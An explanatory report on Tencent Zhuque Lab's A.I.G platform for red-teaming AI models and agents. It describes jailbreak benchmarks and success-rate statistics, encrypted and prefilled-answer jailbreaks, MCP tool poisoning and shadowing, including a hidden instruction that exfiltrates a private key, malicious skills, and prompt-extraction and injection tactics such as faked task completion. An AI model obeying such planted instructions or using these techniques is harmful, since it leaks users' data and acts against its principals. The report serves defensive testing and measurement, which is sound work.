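
Two general sets, cnsafe and safebench, supply 5,330 of the prompts, or 74%. The set on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons has 116, or 1.6%.

Researchers outside Tencent created CNSafe to test DeepSeek's models in Chinese and English, and described it in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They came from Beihang University, two other universities and the security company 360. They based CNSafe's 3,100 test cases on TC260-003, the basic security requirements for generative AI services from the standards committee TC260.

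CNSafe has five categories, divided into 31 subcategories. The first covers content that goes against "core socialist values", including subversion of state power, terrorism, pornography and false information. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Most of these categories concern content safety. Ying and colleagues report results for 29 of the subcategories, none of which is devoted to cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

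They left out the category on sensitive services because judging those answers takes expert knowledge that neither a language model nor an ordinary human reviewer could be relied on to have. An LLM judge can recognise an insult more easily than a wrong drug dose, for example. A.I.G's users face the same difficulty with any prompts about sensitive services.

SafeBench has the same lead author, Zonghao Ying, and covers models that read images as well as text. It used language models to choose 23 risk scenarios and write harmful requests for them, giving 2,300 pairs of text and image. A.I.G also has 2,300 safebench prompts, presumably the text half of each pair. Ying is now a core contributor to A.I.G, so nearly three quarters of its prompts come from datasets that one researcher led. The two sets may therefore miss the same risks, though having the same lead author doesn't make the prompts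 bad.

JailBench is a Chinese-language benchmark with its own layered list of harms, including situations specific to Chinese language and culture. Its makers used a language model to generate more prompts from their starting material. Tencent used JailBench as its example of a dataset in September 2025, but the collection in the technical report includes only a small version of 133 prompts.

Tencent added most of the collection's prompts shortly before the technical report. Its *AI-Infra-Guard v3.4.3* (2025) added the weapons and cyberattack sets in October. On 18 June 2026, Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.14* (2026) added CNSafe, SafeBench and AdvBench, an older set in English. Those three contain 5,850 prompts, or 81% of the total. Without them, the weapons set would make up 8.3% of the collection instead of 1.6%. The imbalance only matters to someone who combines the results from every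 set, because a user can still select the weapons set alone.

### Calculating the attack success rate

Ying and colleagues calculate the attack success rate from the responses that their judges found unsafe:

attack success rate = unsafe responses ÷ all responses × 100%

Testers can calculate a jailbreak success rate per attempt or per prompt. For example, if they try 100 harmful prompts in 20 disguises each and 45 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 2.25%. If those 45 successes involve 30 different prompts, the rate per prompt is 30%. The rate per prompt is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

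An overall rate can also conceal a serious weakness. Suppose a model fails on 40% of the weapons prompts and 2% of all the others, and the tester tries each prompt once:

(0.40 × 116 + 0.02 × 7,132) ÷ 7,248 = 2.6%

A manager who sees only the 2.6% might approve the model. Giving each of the sixteen datasets equal weight would raise the figure to 4.4%, which is still too low to reveal much of the problem. A.I.G's breakdown by harm solves this by letting the manager see the weapons result separately. That result is less precise, because the set has only 116 prompts. If they are treated as a random sample, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. For the same rate on the 3,030 prompts of cnsafe, the margin would be less than two points.

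Judges make mistakes too. Suppose an attack really succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. In 10,000 attempts there are 500 successes, of which the judge finds 450. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 failures. The measured rate is:

0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%

The judge nearly doubles the true rate, and more than half of the successes it reports are false. For a safer model with a true rate of 1%, the same judge would report 5.85%. Attacks on the first model succeed five times as often as attacks on the safer one, but the reported rate is only 1.6 times as high. When most attacks succeed, the judge reports too low a rate, so a true rate of 90% would appear as 81.5%.

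A tester who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct for it:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

To find the two error rates, people have to label a sample of answers by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally reliable for every model and attack, but the judge may well be worse at assessing answers in code, for example. Ying and colleagues found another source of error when they tested a DeepSeek model that reads images. Some attacks made it produce meaningless strings of words, which the judge counted as safe, so the low success rate partly reflected the model's trouble with images.

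A.I.G offers separate judges for harms such as bias, misinformation and leaks of personal data, which may help. *GuidedBench* reviewed 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and concluded that their evaluation systems gave misleading results because they lacked criteria for individual cases. A judge for misinformation is more specific than one for jailbreaks in general, but it still lacks a list of what a harmful answer to a particular prompt would contain. *C-SafeQA* provides 37,660 Chinese prompts and answers with reference labels and the verdicts of seven safety judges. Developers could use such data to measure a judge's errors before relying on it.

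### Comparing models

Yang and colleagues say that success rates allow a direct comparison between models. This is true if the tester keeps everything else the same, including the simulator and the judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a conference presentation on reproducing jailbreaks, gives two published rates, 82.2% for one attack and 88.0% for another, that can't be compared directly because they come from different datasets and target models.

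Ying and colleagues' results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. They first sent the models CNSafe's requests undisguised. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to an average of 9.3% of requests across the four categories they scored, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 22.5%. In English the averages were 12.9% and 62.2%, so testing R1 only in Chinese would have seriously underestimated how often it gave unsafe answers.

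V3 was safer than R1 with plain requests, but R1 was somewhat safer when the researchers added jailbreaks. They sampled 1,000 of the requests, had models such as GPT-4 rewrite them with three types of attack, and asked safety experts to refine the results. V3 failed on 95% to 100% of these prompts in many categories, while R1 typically failed on 80% to 90% in Chinese.

The same study tested Hunyuan, Tencent's own model, which gave unsafe answers to an average of 3.9% of plain requests but only 1.9% of those with jailbreaks. It is odd for attacks to lower the rate. The second set covered fewer categories, which may partly explain the drop, and a guardrail that recognises common attack wording would also lower the rate. Hunyuan's rate was far below DeepSeek's, but it is less certain because people checked only a sample of Hunyuan's answers and all of DeepSeek's answers to the jailbreak prompts.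 The Hunyuan results are for a version from early 2025.

### Tencent's explanation of why defences fail

In September 2025, Tencent argued that the two defences developers rely on, guardrails and safety training, both have basic limits. The lab used this argument to justify testing models before attackers do.

Tencent argues that guardrails are weaker than the models they protect, because developers use small models as guardrails to save time and money. An attacker can write a request in a form that the large model understands but the small one does not. Tencent compares this to a primary school pupil supervising a doctoral student. The pupil lets through a request that looks like nonsense, and the student understands and answers it.

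Newer evidence supports part of this. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a technique that hides malicious instructions in encrypted text, which the system decrypts only after the guardrail has checked it. A more capable guardrail would not necessarily help, because no model can read properly encrypted text without the key. The system would need to check the text again after decrypting it.

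Tencent's comparison also covers only the model's input. A guardrail can check the answer too, and a plain-language answer is easy to read even if the request was hard to read. The attacker can ask for an encoded answer, but then the model must encode it correctly.

Guardrails have also improved since 2025. Wizwand's *Jailbreak Detection on Red-teaming Queries high-risk vulnerabilities*, a page on a website that tracks test results, lists four designs from January 2026. The rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses fell 73%, from 1.871 with the previous generation to 0.505 with the best new design, though none of the designs brought it to zero. This is only weak evidence because the tracker does not define the unit or name the developer. Another design, with a rate of 0.878, checks in two stages. Such a system can presumably use a cheap filter for most messages and a stronger model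 for doubtful ones, which would reduce the conflict between cost and ability that Tencent describes.

If a user chooses a small model as A.I.G's judge, it may fail to understand a disguised answer, as a guardrail can, and record a successful attack as a failure. The test would then be least reliable for the attacks that Tencent considers most dangerous.

The lab's argument about safety training relies on *Language Models Resist Alignment: Evidence From Data Compression*, which won a best paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. According to Tencent, the paper shows that larger and more thoroughly trained models return more strongly to their original behaviour after a developer corrects it. Tencent concludes that safety training may suppress harmful abilities only temporarily, and that a skilful prompt can bring them back.

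The conclusion goes further than the paper. In its experiments, aligned models drifted back towards their earlier behaviour when they were trained further. This is a good reason to test a model again after adapting it to a new task. A jailbreak, however, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it does not cause this drift. If a model refuses a plain request but answers a disguised one, its training may never have covered the disguise.

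Tests of recent models show that refusals can be fragile. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer. The model still had the abilities, as Tencent's argument would predict. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the model had learned to refuse mainly at the start of an answer and had little training in stopping once it had begun. Tencent had added an attack of the same type to A.I.G in June.

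Neglect may also be part of the explanation. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) broke through DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards on 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the subject. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. A general limit on safety training does not explain why a developer would leave a known attack unfixed. The gap between Hunyuan and DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 also suggests that developers can do a lot to prevent common attacks, although that study could not separate the effects of training and guardrails.

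Tencent's practical advice does not depend on the theory. If a model's resistance can collapse when the wording changes, its developer should test many wordings.

### Missing results and later releases

The technical report gives the number of the lab's attacks and datasets, but it does not rank models by their resistance to jailbreaks or include a measured error rate for the judge. It is therefore good evidence of what A.I.G can test, but it provides no evidence about which models pass.

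Tencent's tool can compare models, so not publishing a ranking is a choice. The project's introductory page advertises detailed comparisons, and the 2025 announcement showed a report on several models. Tencent may have commercial reasons for this choice. It develops Hunyuan, and outsiders would reasonably question a table in which its own model did well. It also lists DeepSeek among A.I.G's users. An independent organisation has fewer of these difficulties. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked the safeguards of four leading models in July by the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For a ranking, cost has an advantage over success rate because it reflects how many attempts an attacker needs.

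A.I.G's library of attacks grew quickly in 2026. In May, Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.9* (2026) added more than twenty single-turn operators and six multi-turn ones. The June release that introduced CNSafe also added nine single-turn attacks. In July, Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.5.0* (2026) added a dataset on the misuse of agents' tools, so the technical report's count of sixteen was soon out of date. Cankurt lists four more multi-turn attacks in version 4.5.1, released on 30 July. Scores from May and August may come from quite different tests, so a company tracking its model over time should record the version and settings it used.

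Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0*, released on 26 August 2026, mainly changed other parts of the platform. The jailbreak test received only small repairs, including fixes for a missing software component and for errors in report translation. The release notes list no new jailbreak datasets or model scores. They do list a study of prompt injection against DeepSeek Harness, which suggests that the lab was readier to publish results for agents than for models alone.

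## Finding hidden instructions in agents' tools and skills

An attacker can reach an agent before its user types anything. When an agent connects to an MCP server, it receives a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool. Yang and colleagues point out in Zhuque Lab's technical report that the model treats this text as trusted, although anyone can publish an MCP server.

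The *mcp vulnerability catalog* describes an early demonstration that used a tool for adding two numbers. Hidden text in the tool's description made the agent send out the user's private key along with the sum, while the screen showed only a simple calculation. MCP does not require software to show tool descriptions to users, so a model can follow instructions that its user never sees.

### Tool poisoning and related abuses

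**Tool poisoning** means hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for the attack, credits the term to the security company Invariant Labs and treats it as a special kind of indirect prompt injection. A poisoned description can affect an agent while the model is still deciding what to do, whereas a malicious web page affects it only after the agent opens the page. Ordinary indirect injections succeeded much less often when *MCPTox* moved them into tool descriptions, so an agent's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

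In **tool shadowing**, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another. A weather tool's description might tell the agent to add a recipient to every email. *MCPXKIT* (2025) explains that the agent doesn't have to call the weather tool to be affected, because it has already read the description. An attacker can also give a tool or server a name that resembles a trusted one. In a **rug pull**, a server behaves well until the user approves it, then changes. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), MCP gives the user's software no built-in way to detect that a tool's definition has changed.

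In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeeded against the leading models of the time. They ran each attack 15 times on each combination of a model and a host, the application in which the model runs. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 89.3% of the time on average. With GPT-4o, they succeeded every time in one host and never in Cursor, a code editor. When the researchers put Cursor's developer instructions into the first host, the success rate there fell to 6.7%, or one in 15. But Cursor gave other models little or no protection. The attack succeeded there every time with Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and 93.3% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

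### How A.I.G audits a server

A text search can find a dangerous command in a program, but it cannot tell whether a tool's description matches what the code does. A.I.G gives that job to a language model, which works in three stages:

1. The model gathers information about the project, such as its purpose and structure.
2. It reads the code and descriptions and looks for flaws. It might follow a value from a network request through several files to see whether an outsider could use it to run a command.
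3. It reviews its own findings, removes those that look false and reports the rest with evidence, a severity and a suggested fix.

In each stage, the model chooses a file, reads it and decides what to examine next, up to a fixed number of steps. If the record grows too long, A.I.G replaces the older parts with a summary. Users can assign a strong model to difficult judgements and a cheaper one to sorting. The final review should catch some mistakes, although a model that misinterpreted the code in the second stage may well do so again in the third.

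The model works from detection criteria written in plain language, which Yang and colleagues call **Prompt-as-Rule**. Each rule defines a flaw, lists the signs of it in code and specifies when the model should not report it. The technical report lists ten rules, some for familiar problems such as stolen credentials and others for abuses specific to MCP. All ten require that an attacker be able to trigger the flaw over a network. Much of the text covers exceptions, because models doing this work most often fail by reporting too much.

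A researcher can add such a rule without writing a program, but a model may apply the same rule differently on different days. Zhao and colleagues found A.I.G's results unstable for this reason. Its labels are also inconsistent. The technical report's list of ten rules puts instructions hidden in descriptions under "tool shadowing" and uses "tool poisoning" for tampering with the values a tool returns, but elsewhere the report uses "tool poisoning" in its usual sense. Anyone comparing A.I.G's counts with another scanner's would need to check the definitions first.

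### Source code and live servers

If the user supplies source code, A.I.G reads it without running the server. If the user supplies only the address of a live server, the model has no access to the code, but it can read the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, call the tools and examine their replies. That is enough to look for a poisoned description, because the malicious instructions are in the description itself.

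For other flaws, the model sends the server test inputs, some containing a harmless marker that would reveal a leak. It has to judge the server by the reply alone, because the model itself wrote the suspicious input. When it tries to trick a database, for instance, a reply containing the database's contents proves a flaw, but a reply that merely repeats the input does not count.

Each method can miss hidden instructions, because the published code may differ from the code on the server, and a live server may show no malicious behavior until after the test ends.

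The scanner is also a target, since it reads text that attackers may have written. A comment in the code could tell the model to ignore a flaw or declare the audit finished. A.I.G instructs the model to treat files and tool replies as data and never obey them. The surrounding program also prevents that material from adding tasks or ending the scan, and it blocks access to files outside the project. These limits are stronger protection than the instructions because they hold even if the model is fooled, but they cannot stop a plausible excuse from convincing the model that a dangerous step is legitimate. Tencent strengthened the scanner against planted instructions in May 2026, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often such attacks still work.

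Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier version of the scanner on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve types of attack. With GPT-4o as its model, A.I.G caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. Tencent introduced a new framework for these audits in December 2025, with *AI-Infra-Guard v3.5-rc1* (2025), so the exact figures are out of date.

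### The September 2025 scan

By then, Zhuque Lab had used A.I.G to scan thousands of MCP projects, some from public marketplaces and some from Tencent's own business. *Top 10 MCP vulnerabilities of 2025* (2025) reports more than 4,000 new security risks and coding flaws, and describes the ten most common types.

| Place in list | Issue | What goes wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indirect prompt injection | A tool brings in outside text that contains instructions | Prompt injection |
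| 2 | Command injection | A user's input reaches the computer's command line unchecked | Coding flaw |
| 3 | Remote code execution | A tool runs code without a sandbox | Coding flaw |
| 4 | Hard-coded keys | Passwords or access keys sit in the code | Coding flaw |
| 5 | Tool poisoning | A tool's description contains hidden instructions | Prompt injection |
| 6 | SQL injection | A user's input changes a database query | Coding flaw |
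| 7 | Arbitrary file access | A tool opens files outside its proper folder | Coding flaw |
| 8 | Tool shadowing | One tool's description changes the use of another | Prompt injection |
| 9 | Weak authentication | Strangers can call powerful tools | Coding flaw |
| 10 | Rug pull | A server turns malicious after approval | Either |

Six of the ten are ordinary flaws that could occur in any online service, and three are forms of prompt injection. The tenth, a rug pull, can deliver either kind of attack. The lab's example is a weather tool that works normally three times and then starts collecting and sending out system settings, which requires no hidden instructions.

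Indirect prompt injection can also happen through a server that isn't malicious. In the lab's example, the user asks for a web page that the attacker wrote, and a tool fetches it. Tool poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls normally require a malicious server, so vetting the server's author helps more against them than against indirect prompt injection.

The lab doesn't break the 4,000 down by type, so the total cannot show how common hidden instructions are. *AgentBound* (2025) cites an earlier study that found tool poisoning in 5% of 73 servers, or about four. That sample is too small to establish how common the problem is, and its figure also came from a scanner.

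The lab also does not report how many of its findings people confirmed, and the results of other scans are a reason for caution. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, found that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts they checked by hand were correct. The share of correct alerts was 56% for the pattern-based scanner in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026). In *Hunt Them All*, a study of more than 19,000 MCP projects for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser judged only 4.1% of the flaws identified by AI to be exploitable.

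If half of Zhuque Lab's 4,000 findings were correct, there would be 2,000 real flaws. If 4.1% of the 4,000 were exploitable, there would be about 160 exploitable flaws. The studies used different scanners and definitions, so neither figure is an estimate for A.I.G. The scan is weak evidence of how many flaws MCP projects contain, though it is good evidence that they contain many kinds.

### From servers to skills

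Skills, a route of attack in Tencent Zhuque Lab's DeepSeek Harness test, can carry malicious scripts as well as hidden instructions. In January 2026, the lab warned that an apparently harmless calculator or GIF maker could steal keys or install ransomware. Late that month, attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub, a large skill marketplace, where they were installed 247,000 times, according to the lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026).

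Permissions alone are not enough to identify such skills. When the lab scanned nearly 50,000 skills on ClawHub in April, it found 27,818 that declared a need for network access, most of them presumably for legitimate reasons.

A.I.G's skill audit compares a skill's stated purpose with its contents. A quick search finds clues, such as a script that downloads and runs another program, and a model then reads the relevant files in context. For example, a configuration manager may need to open a password file, but a GIF maker does not. A.I.G can also check suspicious links against Tencent Cloud's records of known threats. The audit never runs the skill. It classifies each skill as normal, suspicious or malicious, using "suspicious" for risky behaviour whose intent is unclear.

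### SkillTrustBench

In June 2026, Zhuque Lab and Wu Baoyuan's research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released SkillTrustBench, a benchmark for skill scanners. They started with 62,652 real skills, cleaned the collection, balanced the sample and planted attacks in some of them. This produced 5,520 cases covering nine types of threat, including insecure code written by developers who meant no harm.

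The main score is called loose F1. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of risky skills that the scanner catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is "loose" because it merges suspicious and malicious skills into one risky class, so a scanner that labels malware as merely suspicious still gets full credit. That is reasonable if a person will check every alarm, but less so if a marketplace blocks malicious skills and only attaches a warning to suspicious ones.

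The public scores on Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* come from a subset of 556 cases: 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, A.I.G had a precision of 97.3%, a recall of 99.7% and a loose F1 of 0.985, the best result. These rates correspond to 389 correct alarms, 11 false alarms and one missed risky skill.

About 70% of the subset is risky, so precision is much higher than it would be in a marketplace where nearly every skill is harmless. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them risky, the number of false alarms would be the false-positive rate multiplied by the 9,900 harmless skills. The last two columns below apply this calculation to the rates that Yang and colleagues report for A.I.G with nine models.

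| Model used by A.I.G | Loose F1 | False-positive rate | False alarms (approx.) | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.985 | 6.6% | 660 | 13% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.984 | 7.2% | 720 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.979 | 1.2% | 120 | 45% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.978 | 2.4% | 240 | 29% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0.974 | 3.0% | 300 | 24% |
| Hy3 Preview | 0.971 | 3.0% | 300 | 24% |
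| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.962 | 5.4% | 540 | 15% |
| Mimo v2.5 | 0.960 | 6.6% | 660 | 13% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.957 | 18.7% | 1,850 | 5% |

Eight of the nine models have false-positive rates between 1.2% and 7.2%, and GPT 5.5's is far higher. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch nearly all 100 risky skills, but staff would have to check about 760 alarms. Gemini 3.5 Flash would miss about four risky skills, but staff would have to check only 216 alarms. In this marketplace, Gemini 3.5 Flash's F1 would be 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.6's would be 0.23, so the leaderboard's order is a poor guide for a marketplace operator.

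The low rates are also imprecise. Gemini's 1.2% comes from two false alarms among 166 normal skills. If those skills were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%, or about 30 to 420 false alarms.

### Who made the test

Zhuque Lab makes A.I.G and also helped to build the benchmark. Neither the benchmark's launch article nor its leaderboard identifies who labelled the cases. The label is clear when the team planted the attack, but someone had to draw the line between "normal" and "suspicious" cases. If the lab's staff drew it, the scanner's results may match the labels partly because the same people decided what counts as risky for both.

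The launch article compared other companies' scanners using DeepSeek v4 Flash but left A.I.G out. Cisco's scanner had a false-positive rate of 24%, while A.I.G's rate with the same model was 3.0%. A.I.G's makers designed the test, so the gap is less convincing than it would be on an independent one.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *MalSkillBench*. They collected 703 malicious skills from the wild and generated 3,214 more. They kept a generated skill only if an agent running it in a sandbox either showed the intended effect or recognised and refused the attack. A small set from other scanners' tests brought the total to 3,944. They added 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub as harmless examples. A.I.G, using GPT-5.4-mini as its model, had the second-best F1 of twelve scanner configurations, at 0.856. It wrongly flagged 620 of the 4,000 harmless skills (15.5%), compared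 with 1,465 for Cisco's scanner in its model-assisted mode.

This supports the lab's view that A.I.G is among the better scanners, but not the near-perfect scores on the lab's own leaderboard. The choice of model may explain part of the gap. Some of the 620 alarms may also be correct, since Guo and colleagues assumed popular skills were harmless if they had passed ClawHub's checks.

A.I.G detected 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but only 74.8% of those that relied on prompt injection. For skills with instructions to insert biased or false material into an agent's answers, the detection rate was 35.8%. Zhao and colleagues had found the same weakness in A.I.G's server audit a year earlier. A script that steals a password leaves evidence in the code, but an instruction to favour one product in every answer can look like a normal part of a shopping skill.

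Attackers have rarely needed such subtle methods so far. Of the 703 skills from the wild, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first, and only 12 were written to take over the agent's goals or instructions. A.I.G still missed 26% of the 703, probably because many contained little more than a short description and the name of the fake component, leaving its model almost nothing to examine.

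## How Zhuque Lab tests agents for prompt injection

Scanning a skill or an MCP server can reveal a hidden instruction but not whether an agent would follow it, so A.I.G has to test the agent itself. It can talk to a finished agent much as a hostile user would. It can also give an agent an ordinary task, plant instructions in the material the agent reads and record which tools the agent then uses. Zhuque Lab introduced the planted-instruction test in August 2026 with 14,560 runs on DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek's program for building and running agents.

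### Attacking an agent through conversation

Many companies build customer-service bots and other agents on hosted platforms such as Dify and Coze, where a tester often has no code to read. A.I.G's conversational test needs only the access a user has. A second agent runs the test with a single tool, which sends the target a message and returns the reply. Yang and colleagues write that the testing agent reads each reply before choosing its next message, up to a fixed number of rounds.

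The tester first works out what the target can do, such as read documents, run code or look up customers' orders. Four workers then attack at the same time, each following a written playbook for one family of risks.

| Risk family | What the target must have | What the worker tries | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Almost any agent qualifies | To extract the developer's instructions, access keys or personal data | The reply contains a real secret |
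| Tool abuse | Tools for files, code or the network | To make the agent run a command, open a forbidden file or fetch a forbidden address | The reply contains the command's output, the file's contents or a planted token |
| Indirect injection | Documents or web pages to read | To hide an instruction in a document | The agent obeys, for example by printing a planted marker |
| Authorisation bypass | User roles, or data from several customers | To get another user's data or an administrator's powers | The agent hands over the data or performs the action |

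Some of these attacks need little skill. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *[Open Source] A.I.G Releases Agent Security Drill SKILL* (2026) describes an assistant that revealed internal pricing rules when someone rephrased a question. The lab also found agents in Tencent's business teams that would run an attacker's commands because their code tool had no sandbox. As an example of an authorisation failure, it cites a Meta customer-service agent that changed the email address on other people's Instagram accounts when asked, which let attackers reset the passwords and take over the accounts.

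A worker starts with a direct question. If the target refuses, the worker tries role play or an encoding, and it uses an open jailbreak only after those fail. To get the developer's instructions, for example, it might ask for them outright, then pose as an auditor, then ask for them in encoded form. It stops looking for a type of weakness once it confirms one case. If the target seems to lack the ability that an attack needs, the worker sends at most one light probe. These rules keep the number of messages down, because each message to a hosted agent costs money and counts towards a usage limit. A.I.G reports the cost of a test as the total number of exchanges.

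Because a worker stops at its first success, the test can show that a weakness exists but doesn't measure the attack success rate. An agent that reveals its instructions when first asked directly gets the same finding as one that reveals them only after several disguised requests, although the transcript shows the difference. Scouting can also mislead the workers. If a developer told an agent never to discuss its tools, the agent may appear to have none, and it would then face very few of the attacks that depend on them.

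A.I.G plants markers where it can, so that it does not have to rely on a model to judge a reply. To test whether an outsider can make the agent fetch a forbidden address, the tester puts a token on a web page it controls and tries to get the agent to open the page. If a text search finds the token in the reply, and the tester's messages never contained it, the agent must have opened the page. This check misses an agent that opens the page without repeating the token.

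For indirect injection, a hidden instruction in a document tells the agent to add a marker to its reply. The marker is weaker evidence, because a careful agent might quote it from the document while warning the user. Yang and colleagues call this evidence "semi-objective". They count a leaked secret as objective evidence, but a model can invent plausible developer instructions, and only the developer can confirm whether they are real.

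This test also only imitates indirect injection. The tester pastes the poisoned document into its own message, so the hidden line arrives with the user's request rather than through a tool. A marker in the reply shows that the agent would write text the attacker asked for, but not that it would take an action such as sending an email.

Tencent added four more playbooks in July 2026. A month earlier, the lab had released a lighter drill as a skill that developers install in a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. For an agent that serves customers, the drill sends between 37 and 49 test inputs of seven types, including direct and indirect prompt injection. It first makes a request plainly, then indirectly, then in encoded form. These inputs account for 30% of the final score. The rest comes from checks on assets (25%), infrastructure (25%), code (15%) and the model (5%). If the score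 is a simple weighted sum, an agent could fail every test input and still get 70 out of 100, so developers worried about prompt injection should check that part separately. The drill can also test the agent that hosts it. If that agent uses a weak model, its attacks could be too poor to reveal how vulnerable it is.

### From source to sink

A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and calls the model again after each step. DeepSeek released its harness as a developer preview. Every part of it, including the model, is a replaceable plug-in. The harness logs everything the model sees, and Zhuque Lab used the log to reconstruct each run.

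In Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test*, the lab explains its method with terms from taint analysis, a way of following untrusted data through a program:

- A **source** is a tool that brings in outside material. For the meeting summariser, it is the tool that opens the minutes.
- **Tainted content** is the attacker's material once a source has passed it to the model, such as minutes with a hidden line.
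- A **sink** is a tool that has an effect on the outside world, such as one that sends email.

An analyst can often trace the path from source to sink in an ordinary program by reading the code, but in an agent, the model's output after each step determines which tool is used next. DeepSeek Harness adds the result of every tool call to the model's next request, so a hidden line in the minutes can influence which tool the agent uses. Whether it does depends on the model, the wording and the task, and the lab had to run the agent many times to find out how often this happened.

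The lab connected six source tools and eight sinks to the harness. The sources returned web pages, documents, emails, chat messages, skills and knowledge-base entries, some of them poisoned. When the agent called a sink to send an email, run a command or transfer money, the sink recorded the request and returned a made-up result without carrying it out. The lab used DeepSeek's own agent loop, tool handling and log. It ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout and switched on no extra protection.

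Each run combined four choices:

- One of 16 channels for the attack, such as a web page, an email header, a code comment, a spreadsheet, a calendar entry or a skill.
- One of two formats. In text format, the lab put the attack into a plain-text version of the material. In file format, it built a real file, and the software had to extract the contents.
- One of 35 targets, meaning the result the attacker wanted. For 32 of them the agent had to call a sink. For the other three it only had to write something, which the lab checked with a planted marker.
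- One of 13 attack methods. The baseline simply stated the instruction, and the other 12 disguised it, for example by claiming high priority, splitting it into pieces or encoding it.

16 × 2 × 35 × 13 = 14,560

The total matches one run per combination, so the lab measured how results varied across attacks but not how often the same attack would succeed if repeated.

Two judges assessed every run. The rule judge was a program that checked whether the agent had called the sink with the right details or printed the marker. The LLM judge read the full record afterwards and classified the attack as a full success, a partial success or a failure. The lab does not report how often either judge was wrong, but it says it has published anonymised code and data from the test, so outsiders could check a sample by hand. The English version of the article is a machine translation that renders "prompt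 injection" as "tooltip injection".

### What the averages hide

The attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs according to the rule judge and 5.3% according to the LLM judge. The judges' results differed more for partial successes, such as an email sent to the wrong address. The rule judge recorded these in 2.0% of runs and the LLM judge in 7.3%.

In 21.6% of runs, the rule judge recorded that the tainted content had reached the model but had no visible effect. Adding the full and partial successes brings the total to 29.2%. The lab does not divide the remaining 70.8% between runs in which the model refused and runs in which it never received the attack, which do not measure the model's resistance. If the model received none of the attacks in that 70.8%, the success rate among those it did receive would be 19% instead of 5.6%. The true rate could be anywhere between the two.

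The kind of target made an even larger difference. According to the LLM judge, attacks fully succeeded in 35.7% of runs when the agent only had to write something, but in 2.5% when it had to call a sink. Each target appeared in 16 × 2 × 13 = 416 runs, so the three writing targets had 1,248 runs and the 32 action targets had 13,312. The overall rate is the weighted average:

(0.357 × 1,248 + 0.025 × 13,312) ÷ 14,560 = (446 + 333) ÷ 14,560 = 5.3%

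The writing targets made up 9% of the runs but produced 57% of the successes. If the lab had chosen equal numbers of writing and action targets, the same agent would have had an overall success rate of about 19%. For a company that wants to know whether its agent will send somebody else's emails, 2.5% is the more useful figure. Zhuque Lab recommends keeping the two kinds of target separate. The gap between them is also a reason for caution about the conversational test, which checks for indirect injection mainly by looking for a marker in the reply.

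The 35.7% average is less certain than one would expect from 1,248 runs, because the runs involved only three targets. One target that nearly always succeeded and two that nearly always failed would give about the same average, and a different set of three might give a very different one.

The harness recorded calls to sinks in 641 runs (4.4%), nearly twice the 333 full successes on action targets. In some of the other runs with sink calls, the agent presumably called the tool the attacker wanted but with the wrong details. The attacker would not get the intended result, but a transfer to the wrong account can still hurt the user.

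### Claims that a task is finished

The lab gives success rates for six of its 13 methods, each based on 560 runs per format (16 channels × 35 targets). The most successful of these claimed that the agent's task was already complete and presented the attacker's request as the next step, rather than ordering the agent to drop its task.

| Attack method | Text, rule judge | Text, LLM judge | Files, rule judge | Files, LLM judge |
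|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked completion | 16.6% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Obfuscation | 13.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 8.8% |
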